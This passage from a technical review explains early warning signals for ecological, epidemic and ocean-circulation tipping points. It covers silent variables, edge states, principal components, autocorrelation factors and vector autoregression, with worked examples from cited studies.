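A different error appeared when competition was fairly weak. The scores correctly identified the first two or three species to disappear, but sometimes their loss caused all the others to disappear too. The fluctuations contained information about the first threshold but not about the cascade that followed. Lever and colleagues suggest counting the species with negative scores as a rough guide to this danger. Before a total collapse, an average of about seven out of ten species had negative scores.

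In these communities, the species with the strongest signals are the ones whose numbers will change most. The predator model follows the same rule, even though the predator gives little or no signal. At the fold, juvenile density rises by 7.7 and predator density falls by 0.7, the same ratio as in the slow direction. But that fall of 0.7 is almost nine tenths of the predator population. A rare species can therefore be close to extinction and still make up only a small part of the slow direction.

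### Diatoms in Foy Lake

Field ecologists usually don't have the equations for the systems they study and can't control the disturbances. The diatom record from Foy Lake in Montana covers about 7,000 years and 109 species, with 800 samples spaced 5 to 20 years apart. *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* shows that these species gave warning unevenly. For example, the variance of *Cymbella cymbiformis* rose before the regime shift, while that of *Amphora veneta* fluctuated with no relation to it. Skewness and autocorrelation showed no clear trend across the community.

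This agrees with the models, but it is weak evidence for them. The analysis used windows of only ten samples. Even if the samples were independent, each variance estimate would have a standard error of nearly half the true value, so a moderate rise in one species' variance could easily go undetected. With 109 species, a few would also show rising variance by chance. It is also not certain that the lake passed a fold. Several lakes in the region changed at about the same time, which suggests that the climate drove the change.

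The researchers got a clearer signal from Fisher information, an index that combines all species and falls when the community's composition becomes less orderly. It declined steadily for about 2,000 years, starting about 4,500 years ago. But the index measures order rather than recovery, so its decline does not show which species, if any, were recovering more slowly. The researchers also caution that a species that gives a good warning in Foy Lake may be useless in another lake.

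### Looking towards the edge state

Climate scientists face the same choice with the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. They usually summarize it by its strength, the volume of water it moves per second. Lohmann and colleagues argue that strength can be the wrong observable for detecting critical slowing down. Because large fluctuations move the system towards the edge state, they propose computing that state in a model and then monitoring the quantities that differ most between it and the present state.

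They first show this in a model by the oceanographer Henry Stommel, which divides the ocean into a warm, salty equatorial box and a cold, fresher polar one. T and S are the differences in temperature and salinity between the boxes, scaled so that equal values have equal and opposite effects on density:

dT/dt = η − T − |T − S|T

dS/dt = 1 − 0.3S − |T − S|S

The strength of the circulation is T − S. A strong flow in either direction evens out both differences, and the last term in each line represents this effect. The control parameter η is the temperature contrast imposed by the atmosphere, and the strong circulation disappears in a fold at η ≈ 2.55.

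Lohmann and colleagues lowered η slowly from 3.0, with small independent disturbances to T and S. Before the collapse, the variance of the circulation strength T − S doubled. The variance of T + S rose far more and more steadily, and that of 2T − S hardly changed. Solving the covariance equation at two fixed values of η, with disturbances of strength 1, gives the same ranking:

| Observable | Variance at η = 3.0 | Variance at η = 2.6 | Increase |
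|---|---|---|---|
| T + S | 2.17 | 9.33 | 4.3 times |
| S | 1.03 | 4.03 | 3.9 times |
| T | 0.34 | 1.26 | 3.7 times |
| T − S (circulation strength) | 0.57 | 1.24 | 2.2 times |
| 2T − S | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.2 times |

The slow direction at the fold is about (1, 1.7), so the temperature and salinity differences, T and S, rise and fall together. Their movements add in T + S, partly cancel in T − S, and almost cancel in 2T − S. Oceanographers call the combination of warm and salty "spiciness". A change in spiciness alone doesn't alter the density difference, so the strength of the circulation stays the same.

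The edge state can be used to estimate the slow direction at the fold well before the system reaches the threshold. At η = 3.0, when the system still has most of the way to go to the threshold, the present state is at T = 1.70 and S = 0.94, and the edge state is at T = 2.83 and S = 2.76. The direction from the present state to the edge state is within two degrees of the slow direction at the fold.

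Lohmann and colleagues found larger differences between variables in a model with more boxes, which describes the salinity of five parts of the world ocean. Because total salt is fixed, four salinities determine the model's state. They increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic until shortly before the collapse. The variance of salinity grew about tenfold in the northern and tropical Atlantic and stayed almost the same in the Southern Ocean and the Indo-Pacific. A weighted difference between tropical and northern salinity, chosen to point at the edge state, had almost twenty times its initial variance.

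### A test with 83 observables

Lohmann and colleagues ran the most demanding test in Veros, a three-dimensional model of the global ocean. They defined 83 observables, including the temperature, salinity and density of each ocean basin at three depths and the strength of the main currents. For most observables, the edge state lay between the strong and the collapsed circulation. But in the deep Atlantic it was colder and fresher than either, so they expected fluctuations to increase most there.

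Researchers randomly disturbed sea surface temperature and salinity and compared long simulations far from the collapse of the circulation and close to it. The variability of most observables changed little. The standard deviation at least doubled for deep temperature and salinity in the northern and tropical Atlantic, and it rose by a similar amount for salinity at intermediate depth in the North Atlantic. The strength of the circulation became slightly less variable, and no other observable's variability fell more.

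This is better evidence than a search for rising variances after the event, because the edge state singled out the deep Atlantic before the test. The prediction was not perfect, since the deep South Atlantic responded less than the north. The explanation is also not quite certain, because Veros has several versions of the strong circulation, and switching between them could account for some of the larger fluctuations. Lohmann and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main cause, because these versions also differ in many observables that did not become more variable.

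The result is hard to apply to the real ocean. Few instruments have measured the deep Atlantic regularly, and its temperature and salinity change so slowly that estimating their variance reliably would require a very long record. The best observable in theory can therefore be worse in practice than one with a weaker but faster signal. Lohmann and colleagues suggest that a model with an interactive atmosphere, which has more fast processes, might have a different edge state and therefore different best observables.

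### What an edge state costs

An edge state is unstable, so a simulation that starts near it soon drifts away. Researchers find it by edge tracking. They take one ocean state that leads to a strong circulation and one that leads to collapse, average the two, and run the model from the average to see which outcome follows. The average then replaces the original state that had the same outcome. After several bisections, the two states are very similar but still lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the outcomes. The researchers run the model from both states until the runs begin to separate, then bisect again. Repeating this moves the pair along the boundary towards the edge state.

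Following the boundary is easy in a small conceptual model. *Limits to predictability of the asymptotic state* (2023) reports 2,000 rounds, which together follow it for about 5,000 years. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025) notes that in larger models, finding out where a single starting state leads can take hundreds of simulated years.

Lohmann and Lucarini (2024), in *Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, computed the edge state for the ocean model Veros in 60 rounds of seven bisections, with each run continued for 500 years. They could not use the circulation strength to judge whether the computation had converged, because it settled after a few rounds while the deep ocean kept changing for 30 to 40 rounds. The computation took about 210,000 simulated years, on top of almost 600,000 from 199 earlier runs of 3,000 years each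 that mapped the possible outcomes. This much simulation was feasible only because the model has a coarse grid.

An edge state from a single model may reflect that model's flaws, so Lohmann and colleagues call for agreement between several. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, found an edge state in the roughly one-degree ocean component of a leading climate model. The estimate settled after about 1,050 years along the boundary. There is some agreement with earlier results, since the deep North Atlantic is colder and fresher in the edge state than in either stable state, as it is in Veros and in a simpler model that includes an atmosphere.

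To make the calculation feasible, Börner and colleagues kept the atmospheric conditions and sea ice fixed, apart from a repeating seasonal cycle. This removes nearly all random weather, so their simulations do not show which observables would fluctuate more near a threshold. They do suggest that the net effect of surface heat and fresh water on the density of the North Atlantic could be a useful observable, and it is easier to measure than the deep ocean. This effect is close to zero at the edge state, positive during a recovery, when surface water becomes denser, and negative during a collapse, when it becomes lighter. A change of sign could therefore mark the start of a collapse, but it would not warn of one in advance, as slowing down might.

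### How common are silent variables?

No study has counted silent variables across a representative sample of systems. Boerlijst and colleagues found three silent collapses in published models and inferred that such collapses are not extremely rare, but two of the three occur at opposite thresholds of the same model. They leave open how general the result is.

The answer also depends on whether "silent" means that a variable shows no signal at all or that its change is too small to detect in time. A complete lack of signal, as in the adult prey, requires a special structure, and Masuda's result rules it out in cooperative systems where every variable can influence every other. Changes too small to detect in time seem much more common. They occurred in two of the four salinities in the box model and in the great majority of the 83 observables in Veros. Boerlijst and colleagues expect this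 problem to become more common as systems gain variables, because the slow direction is then one among many.

*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) reports that in several models the strength of the Atlantic circulation gives no warning before the circulation collapses. It also describes studies that searched a simulated collapse for regions and variables with rising variability and found just as many with falling variability. Reporting only the increases would have given an impressive but meaningless result. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) raises the same concern about choosing observables, filters or alarm levels to fit past transitions, since those choices may fail on the next one. It also describes linked systems in which an observer can foresee the upstream system tipping but not the downstream one.

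Identifying the silent variables in advance requires knowing both the slow direction near the threshold and the pattern of disturbances. Boerlijst and colleagues remark that these are often known only after the collapse. The edge state can provide the direction earlier, but finding it requires a realistic model and a known alternative state. If there are several alternative states, each may have its own edge state, and a different pattern of disturbances can change which one the fluctuations approach.

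Lohmann calls the choice of observable a catch-22. Early warning signals were appealing because they were supposed to work without a detailed model. But a researcher who finds rising variance in an arbitrary observable needs such a model to tell whether it comes from slowing down, and whether the transition ahead would be large or small. Even with a model, the researcher can't be sure that the real system has the same slow direction. Lohmann recommends using models to choose observables that also make physical sense, checking that long enough records of them exist, and only then looking for the signal in the data.

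## Can the slow direction be found from fluctuations alone?

Close to a threshold, readings spread out along the slow direction, so an analyst with records of many variables might be able to estimate that direction from the data, without a model of the system. Several methods attempt this by combining many series into one, chosen to have either the largest or the slowest fluctuations.

### Widest or slowest

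A set of weights g turns the deviations z into a single series, y = gᵀz, with variance gᵀCg. Principal component analysis chooses the weights, scaled to length one, that make this variance as large as possible. The solution is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix C with the largest eigenvalue σ:

Cg = σg

The combined series is the first principal component, and σ is its variance. Near the threshold, the covariance matrix C is approximately a multiple of vvᵀ, so its leading eigenvector g approaches the slow direction v.

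Principal components do not depend on the order of the readings, as Haugen, Rajaratnam and Switzer (2015) point out in *Extracting Common Time Trends from Concurrent Time Series*. They study an alternative, maximum autocorrelation factors, which chooses the weights that maximize the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ of y.

The change in y from one reading to the next has a variance of 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of y. If D is the covariance matrix of the one-step changes in all the variables, that variance also equals gᵀDg. Therefore

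ρ = 1 − gᵀDg/(2gᵀCg)

The largest ρ comes from the smallest ratio of gᵀDg to gᵀCg. At the minimum, a small change in g leaves the ratio unchanged, which requires

Dg = κCg

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and κ is the ratio. The solution with the smallest κ gives the first factor, whose autocorrelation is 1 − κ/2.

The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose that A and B are independent variables with these properties:

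| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Variance of one-step change | 180 | 0.1 |
| κ | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The first principal component is A, which accounts for 99 per cent of the total variance. But an analyst looking for slow recovery would want B, the first autocorrelation factor, which recovers about 45 times more slowly than A.

Principal components also depend on the units of measurement. If B is a mass in grams and the analyst switches to milligrams, its variance becomes 1,000,000 and B becomes the first principal component. The variance of its one-step change also grows a millionfold, so κ stays at 0.1 and the first factor is still B. Haugen and colleagues prove that rescaling the variables or mixing them invertibly does not change the factors. The new variables can be combined into the same set of series as the old ones, so the most autocorrelated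 series is the same.

Standardising every variable to a variance of 1 removes the dependence on units, but principal component analysis would still not identify B. In this example, all combinations would then have the same variance, so the method could not distinguish between them. Repeating the standardisation in every window would also erase any rise in the variance of individual variables.

The weakness of autocorrelation factors is that they pick out trends. Haugen and colleagues illustrate this with a series of pure noise and a straight upward line of equal variance. Principal component analysis ranks the two equally, while the first autocorrelation factor is entirely the line. This suits Haugen and colleagues, who want to extract shared trends from tree rings, but someone looking for slowing down has to remove trends first.

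The weights of a factor differ from the slow direction v. In a reversible system, they are the left eigenvector w, so the factor is the weighted sum that behaves like a one-variable system. An analyst can recover the slow direction by calculating the covariance of each variable with the factor. These covariances form the vector Cg, which is close to a multiple of v near the threshold.

### Degenerate fingerprinting

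In *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, Held and Kleinen (2004) projected the data onto the first principal component and tracked the autocorrelation of the result. They call the method degenerate because it looks for the signal in the strongest natural fluctuations, whereas climate researchers looking for the "fingerprint" of a cause usually choose a pattern that avoids them.

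They tested the method on the Atlantic overturning circulation in CLIMBER2, a simplified climate model, using salinities throughout the Atlantic. They combined the data into 50-year steps so that faster processes would average out. If the autocorrelation between successive steps is c, the recovery rate is −ln(c)/50 per year.

In a 50,000-year simulation, carbon dioxide was slowly raised from 280 to 800 parts per million, until the circulation collapsed. The circulation's strength declined almost linearly, with no sign of the approaching threshold. The autocorrelation c rose noisily, and a straight line fitted to it reached 1 at the time of the collapse, within the margin of error.

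Held and Kleinen took their salinity pattern from the simulation closest to the threshold, which nobody could do for the real ocean without a model. When they applied the same pattern to a version of the model in which heat and salt mixed differently, the estimated recovery rate did not fall as close to zero as it had in the standard version. They attribute this to having fitted the pattern to that standard version.

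The method also needs long records. By their formula, estimating the recovery rate to within 20 per cent takes a record at least 50 recovery times long, the recovery time being the inverse of the rate. At c = 0.9, the recovery time is about 500 years, so the record would have to cover at least 25,000 years. A record of 10,000 years leaves an error of about 32 per cent. The required length increases as the system nears the threshold, because the recovery time grows.

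*A modified method for detecting incipient bifurcations in a dynamical system* (Livina and Lenton, 2007) replaces the lag-1 autocorrelation with detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how fluctuations around local trends grow with the length of the time window. This improves the estimate for climate records, whose correlations often decay more slowly than exponentially.

Extending the line to predict the date of a collapse works less well in other models. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) reports that, in a box model, an observable closely aligned with the slow direction gave the most certain date, but that date was still biased. When the circulation collapsed in a single step, the date estimated from the circulation's strength was much too late until just before the threshold.

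### Do the methods find the slowest recovery?

In *Finding the direction of lowest resilience in multivariate complex systems*, Weinans, Lever and colleagues (2019) tested both methods on simulated systems, where they could measure recovery directly. One model describes a grazed plant in three patches linked by migration, another describes vegetation and rainfall in four regions of the Sahara, and a third describes five genes that regulate each other.

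Each system was disturbed along every autocorrelation factor and in 1,000 random directions. In the plant and Sahara models, the disturbance along the first factor took longest to fade. In the gene network, this disturbance outlasted those along the other factors, but some random disturbances lasted longer. The gene network is reactive, meaning some disturbances grow before they shrink. It also spirals back to its resting state, so a disturbance soon leaves the direction in which it began.

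To find out how much data the methods need, Weinans and colleagues calculated the directions from 100 random blocks of each record and lengthened the blocks until the results agreed. This took about 60,000 readings for the plant and Sahara models and 20,000 for the gene network. Somewhat fewer would be enough, because the readings were closer together than necessary. With the same number of readings, slightly wider spacing improved the estimates. Even wider spacing made the autocorrelation factors inaccurate but did not affect the principal components. The same test can show whether a field record is long enough to give a stable direction, but not whether that direction is the right one.

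Weinans and colleagues also varied how strongly random disturbances affected each patch in the plant model, while keeping their total strength constant. When all three patches received equal disturbances, both methods found the slow direction. Principal components became unreliable as soon as the disturbances differed, because a patch with stronger disturbances varies more regardless of how quickly it recovers. Autocorrelation factors still worked when the differences were moderate, but both methods failed when the differences were large.

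When disturbances struck only one patch, the first factor pointed to the other two patches. Disturbances reach those patches only through migration, which smooths them, so successive readings are similar even if recovery is fast.

### The leading eigenvalue as a signal

The variance of the first principal component, which is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, can serve as an early warning signal. Chen, O'Dea and colleagues (2019), in *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions*, propose tracking this eigenvalue and its dominance over the others. They measure dominance by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This ratio approaches 1 as the rank-one term dominates the covariance matrix.

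Three models simulated harvested biomass, lake nutrients and water plants, each on a grid of 400 cells with different conditions in each cell and exchange between neighbours. Both signals rose before the transition in all three models. In the harvesting model, they rose more consistently than the variance or correlation between cells at a single moment. The eigenvector's largest entries also marked the most vulnerable part of the grid, where groups of cells, taken on their own, recovered most slowly.

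As a control, Chen and colleagues used a model without a threshold in which each cell's average level rose at a different rate. The variance between cells increased strongly, with Kendall's τ above 0.74, while the largest eigenvalue stayed flat. The eigenvalue measures fluctuations over time around each cell's own average, so differences between the averages do not affect it.

These tests suited principal components because every cell received independent disturbances of equal strength. Chen and colleagues show that the approach also works with other patterns of disturbance if they are not concentrated on one patch.

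The largest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix comes out too high when there are few readings per variable. For 400 independent series with a variance of 1, the true value is 1, but random-matrix theory predicts an estimate of about 2.7 from 1,000 readings and 5.8 from 200. Chen and colleagues reduce this bias by shrinkage, which averages the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has fewer unknowns.

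The leading component's share of the total variance rose unevenly in six ocean simulations of the overturning circulation, each with more fresh water than the last. Feng, Viebahn and Dijkstra (2014), in *Deep ocean early warning signals of an Atlantic MOC collapse*, report shares of 26.3, 24.1, 24.6, 37.1, 30.5 and 37.6 per cent. Kendall's τ for these values is 0.6, which six numbers in random order would reach about 7 per cent of the time. The share need not rise in every system. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) notes that a transition can become more organised on a large scale while the detailed spatial pattern becomes harder to summarise with a few components.

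### Thirteen indicators compared

*Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss* (Weinans, Quax and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 indicators on simulated communities of plants and pollinators. Some average the variance or autocorrelation of all species, while others take the highest value of any species. Several use the first principal component or the first autocorrelation factor. The rest include the average strength of correlation between species, as well as mutual information, which measures how much information one reading gives about the next without assuming a linear relationship.

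The researchers used one community of four species and two of 20 species. In one of the larger communities, all species died out at the threshold, and in the other only five of the ten pollinators did. The researchers lowered the pollinators' growth rates in 50 steps, recorded 10,000 readings at each step, and used Kendall's τ to measure how consistently each indicator rose.

With complete, accurate data, all 13 rose, though less consistently before the partial collapse. The table shows the results with deliberately degraded data.

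| Change to the data | Held up best | Failed or weakened most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings per step instead of 10,000 | Average variance, average autocorrelation | Share of variance in first component, κ of first factor, average correlation between species |
| Readings much further apart | Indicators based on variance, especially average variance | Indicators based on autocorrelation, variance of first factor |
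| Measurement errors added | Average variance, average autocorrelation, autocorrelation of first factor | Mutual information |
| Disturbances proportional to abundance | Most indicators based on autocorrelation | Most indicators based on variance |

In the last row, falling growth rates reduce the abundances, which makes the disturbances smaller. This counteracts the rise in variance but leaves autocorrelation largely unaffected. Degenerate fingerprinting also tracks an autocorrelation, but it failed in the 20-species communities, probably because it uses a principal component to choose the direction.

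Weinans and colleagues also calculated the indicators from only half the species. Before the partial collapse, the result depended mainly on how many of the pollinators that later collapsed were in the sample. In some samples, the community appeared to become more stable. The best samples gave a clearer warning than the full set of species, so including species that take no part in a transition weakens the signal.

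No indicator was best in every test, but in several the simple averages did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. The researchers recommend using principal components and autocorrelation factors to identify which species a transition would affect, not to predict the transition.

Reactivity made little difference here, although it had caused errors in finding the slowest direction in the gene network. Finding that direction is harder than building an indicator that rises as recovery slows, because the indicator can rise even if its weights are somewhat wrong.

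### Sparse records of an approaching epidemic

Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* whether several poor records are better than one. They simulated West Nile virus, which circulates between mosquitoes and birds and also infects people and horses. An epidemic becomes possible when R₀, the average number of new infections that each infection causes in a fully susceptible population, exceeds 1. Small outbreaks take longer to die out as R₀ rises toward 1.

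The test used 100 simulations in which R₀ rose from 0.7 to 1 over 428 weeks and 100 in which it stayed at 0.8. An indicator's score is the probability that it rises more consistently in a randomly chosen simulation with rising R₀ than in one with constant R₀. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With complete weekly data, combining series had little advantage on average. Indicators from a single series scored 0.79 on average (range 0.68 to 0.88), compared with 0.81 (range 0.56 to 0.94) for those from several series. The best was the average variance of the series for mosquitoes and for a bird species that carries the virus without symptoms. The worst was the share of variance in the first component, calculated from the human and horse data.

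When the researchers removed readings or assumed that surveillance detected only 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of cases, all indicators deteriorated, but those based on several series deteriorated less, so the difference widened. The indicators based on several series also used up to four times as many readings, so the comparison does not show that dividing a fixed number of readings among several hosts would be better than monitoring one host closely.

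Variance was more useful than autocorrelation in this model: for single series, variance scored 0.86 on average and autocorrelation 0.73. Infections are so rare far from the threshold that the records contain long runs of zeros, which make the autocorrelation erratic.

In contrast to earlier findings, Delecroix and colleagues found no evidence that the hosts most involved in transmission give better warning. This is consistent with the theory of the slow direction, because how early a variable gives warning depends on the share of its own variance that comes from that direction. That share may be high for every host, since all the infections belong to the same chain of transmission.

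### Largest is not fastest-growing

The main objection to these methods is that they look for the direction in which a system varies most, but a warning requires the direction in which its variability grows. Lohmann and colleagues point out that these directions may differ. The difference can be serious, as it is for the variables A and B.

Suppose that B is nearing a fold and its autocorrelation rises from 0.95 to 0.99, while A does not change. If the disturbances stay constant, B's variance rises from 1 to about 5.1. The first principal component is still A, so its variance and autocorrelation stay the same. Its share of the total variance falls from 99 to 95 per cent, as it would if the system were moving away from a threshold. B becomes the first component only when its variance exceeds 100, and by then only a ten-thousandth of the original distance to the fold is left.

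Autocorrelation factors would find B immediately, but they have a similar weakness. If the data included an unrelated variable with a constant autocorrelation of 0.995, that variable would be the first factor, and the slowing of B would appear only in the second. Tracking several factors helps if the analyst can match them from one window to the next.

A direct remedy is to search for the combination whose variance has grown most between an early and a late period. For A and B, this gives the right answer. With many variables, however, the search also finds growth due to chance. For 20 independent series that have not changed, with 100 readings in each period, random-matrix theory predicts that the search will find a combination whose variance appears to have quadrupled.

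The edge state avoids this problem because it fixes the direction before anyone looks for a trend, but it requires a model. Lohmann and Gottwald propose a method that needs only data. They link every pair of recorded states, with stronger links between more similar states, and imagine a random walk along the links. The observables are the patterns that this walk evens out most slowly. Because the links can follow a curved path through the data, these observables need not be weighted sums. They obtained strong warnings with this method in simple models and in a global ocean model.

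The objection still partly applies to this technique, called a diffusion map, because it uses the distances between states but not their order in time. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve in every direction, its slowest pattern is the first principal component of the rescaled data. A diffusion map can improve on principal components only when the fluctuations are lopsided or curved, as when a system makes excursions towards an edge state.

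Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024), in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*, calculate a warning signal separately at each location and map the results instead of combining the series. They tested this on a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which begins to shed regular eddies at a Hopf bifurcation. The map picked out the wake where the eddies would form, including a narrow gap directly behind the cylinder where theory predicted no signal in the horizontal flow. An observer who knows roughly how large the affected region should be can ignore isolated alarms and wait for a connected area of that size. But the map can't reveal slowing that shows only in a combination of locations, and uneven disturbances can distort it.

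Shared disturbances can mislead even a method that uses the order of the readings. In the example by Morr and colleagues, X nears a fold while Y always recovers at a rate of 1, and one source of noise affects both. An analyst who records both variables could calculate the first autocorrelation factor:

| Distance a | Recovery rate of X | Autocorrelation of X | Autocorrelation of first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
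| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Over the first three quarters of the distance, the factor's autocorrelation falls even though X is slowing down. When X and Y recover at different rates, a shared shock cancels out at first in some combinations of them, then appears gradually as the faster variable recovers. This makes those combinations look smooth and therefore slow. When the rates are equal, the effect disappears and every combination has an autocorrelation of 0.37.

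The factor later rises clearly, and earlier than the misleading difference between X and Y, but its autocorrelation still makes X's recovery look slower than it is. Covariances at a single moment cannot correct this, because they depend on the disturbances as well as on recovery. The missing information is in the covariances between each variable and the later values of the others, which fitted autoregressive models use.

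## Can the dominant eigenvalue be estimated directly?

An analyst can separate slow recovery from strong disturbances by measuring how each reading depends on the one before. The usual method is vector autoregression, which fits this model to the records of several variables:

X(n+1) = c + A·X(n) + noise

X(n) lists the values of all variables at reading n, and c is a list of constants. Each entry of the matrix A gives the effect of one variable on the next value of another. In *Detection of bifurcations in noisy coupled systems from multiple time series*, Williamson and Lenton (2015) fitted the model in moving windows to look for approaching thresholds.

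The least-squares estimate of A minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. It is A = C₁C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix and C₁ contains the covariances between each variable's next value and every variable's present value. With a single variable, A is the lag-1 autocorrelation.

In the linear theory, a time step dt multiplies any deviation by A = exp(J·dt), where J is the Jacobian. Therefore J = ln(A)/dt, where ln is the matrix logarithm. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue μ of A corresponds to the eigenvalue ln(μ)/dt of J. The dominant eigenvalue of J reaches the threshold when its real part is zero, which is when the corresponding eigenvalue of A has size 1.

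A deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in −1/ln(μ) steps. This recovery time is 19.5 steps for μ = 0.95 and 49.5 steps for μ = 0.98, so a small error in estimating μ can hide a large change in recovery time.

The method copes well with the example that misled autocorrelation factors, in which X nears a fold, Y always recovers at a rate of 1, and both receive the same shocks. With one reading per unit of time and enough data, the fit gives these eigenvalues:

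| Distance a | Eigenvalue for X | Eigenvalue for Y | Autocorrelation of first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The shared shocks change both C₁ and C, but their effects cancel in C₁C⁻¹. Recording only X + Y and X − Y would give the same eigenvalues, because mixing the variables changes the entries of A but not its eigenvalues. In the first half of the table, however, the largest eigenvalue belongs to Y and stays constant, so an analyst who tracked only that eigenvalue would miss most of the approach to the transition.

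### Thresholds with oscillations

Several variables together can oscillate as they recover. The matrix A then has pairs of complex eigenvalues, each with a size and an angle. If the size is 0.9 and the angle is 0.5 radians, deviations shrink by a tenth per step and complete a cycle every 12.6 steps.

At a Hopf bifurcation, the size of the dominant eigenvalue reaches 1 while its angle stays away from zero, so the autocorrelation of a single series need not approach 1. If two variables rotate evenly around their resting values, the lag-1 autocorrelation of each is the eigenvalue's size times the cosine of its angle. For an angle of 0.5 radians, this reaches only 0.88 at the threshold.

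Williamson and Lenton simulated a Hopf bifurcation and estimated the eigenvalues from windows of 60 readings. The decay rate fell towards zero as expected, and the frequency hardly changed. They also tested a frictionless version of the ball in a flattening valley. Its oscillations do not decay, so there is no slowing down to detect, but their frequency falls in proportion to the fourth root of the distance to the threshold. The fitted model recovered this fall from windows of 100 readings.

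### How errors reach the eigenvalues

For one series of m readings, the standard error of μ is about √((1 − μ²)/m). With μ = 0.95 and 100 readings, the standard error is 0.031, and estimates one standard error below and above μ give recovery times of 12 and 53 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes almost 1,000 readings. Least squares also underestimates μ in short records, by about 0.04 in the 100-reading example.

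With several variables, Williamson and Lenton give a standard error for each entry of A. They say that with more than three variables, one can usually give only a worst-case bound on the error in the eigenvalues. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, estimate this error for two variables in two ways. The delta method multiplies the error in each entry by the eigenvalue's sensitivity to that entry, then adds the squares. The Monte Carlo method draws 1,000 random versions of A, calculates the eigenvalues of each and measures their spread. The two methods gave nearly the same result.

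Both calculations assume that the errors in the entries are independent, which can be far from true. In the lake with two joined basins, the basins' readings are so similar that the fit can barely separate their effects on the next reading. If it overestimates one effect, it underestimates the other, and the errors largely cancel in the slow eigenvalue. With r = 0.2 and 1,000 readings, the standard error of that eigenvalue is 0.018, but assuming independence gives 0.061.

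A formula that includes these correlations exists for any number of variables. If Ω is the covariance matrix of the noise in one step, and v and w are the right and left eigenvectors, scaled so that wᵀv = 1, then for a real eigenvalue

(standard error)² ≈ (wᵀΩw)(vᵀC⁻¹v)/m

The result is never smaller than the error for a single series with the same μ. Like the delta method, the formula fails when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a tiny change in A can then change them greatly.

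### Three test cases

Hobden and colleagues compared the fitted eigenvalues with the autocorrelation of each variable in systems approaching three kinds of threshold. In each test, a control parameter λ fell slowly to zero, where the resting state lost its stability. Independent disturbances of equal strength acted on both variables.

The first test was a fold with a fast variable x and a slower variable y:

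0.1 dx/dt = y²(1 + y) − x

dy/dt = λ − x

As λ falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the slower recovery rate drops from 1.9 to 0.22, while the faster one rises from 8.1 to 9.8. The fitted eigenvalues followed both changes. The autocorrelation of y rose unevenly, while that of x showed no useful trend. At the fold, the slow direction is (0, 1), which has no x component, so x is a silent variable. Vector autoregression improved little on the autocorrelation of y here, but it did not require the analyst to know in advance which variable to watch.

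The second test used a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which a large, stable oscillation already exists before the threshold and the system jumps to it when the resting state loses stability. Both variables showed a clear rise in autocorrelation. Hobden and colleagues attribute this to a window much longer than the oscillation, but their window lasted 25 time units and a cycle lasted 21. A more likely reason is that a cycle spans about 210 readings, so the rotation between neighbouring readings is too small to affect their correlation.

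The fit also gave a pair of complex eigenvalues, which indicated that oscillations would follow. At one point it failed to detect the rotation and returned two separate real eigenvalues instead. Even a perfect fit could not have predicted the jump, because the eigenvalues beforehand can be exactly the same as those before a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, where oscillations start small and grow gradually. The difference lies in the nonlinear terms. According to Dylewsky and colleagues, distinguishing abrupt from gradual bifurcations in advance is an open problem.

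The third test, a singular Hopf bifurcation, was the hardest for single-series indicators:

0.01 dx/dt = y − x²(1 + x)

dy/dt = λ − x

Solving for the eigenvalues at fixed values of λ shows why:

| λ | Slower recovery rate | Faster recovery rate | Oscillation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 127 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 17 | none |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

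The slower rate increases over more than three quarters of the distance, as if the system were becoming more stable. The two rates meet at 10, when λ is about 0.09. From there the variables oscillate together, and their common decay rate falls to zero. It drops below the starting value of 0.79 only in the last 2 per cent of the distance.

In the simulation, the autocorrelation of y fell and that of x rose unevenly. The dominant eigenvalue was also misleading, but the other eigenvalue gave a clear warning because its recovery rate fell steadily from the start. Hobden and colleagues suggest extending this trend to estimate when the transition will occur, although the result will probably be too early because the decline slows once the two recovery rates have met.

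The faster rate is also easier to measure, provided the readings are frequent. At the start, 1,000 readings taken 0.005 units apart can determine it to within about 8 per cent at best, compared with 70 per cent for the slower rate. If the readings were 0.1 units apart, only about three millionths of a fast deviation would remain by the next reading, and the informative eigenvalue would be undetectable in the noise.

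These are single simulations of two-variable systems with every variable measured. Hobden and colleagues expect vector autoregression to need more data than single-series autocorrelation to reach the same precision, because it estimates more quantities.

### Fifty metrics, 2,500 coefficients

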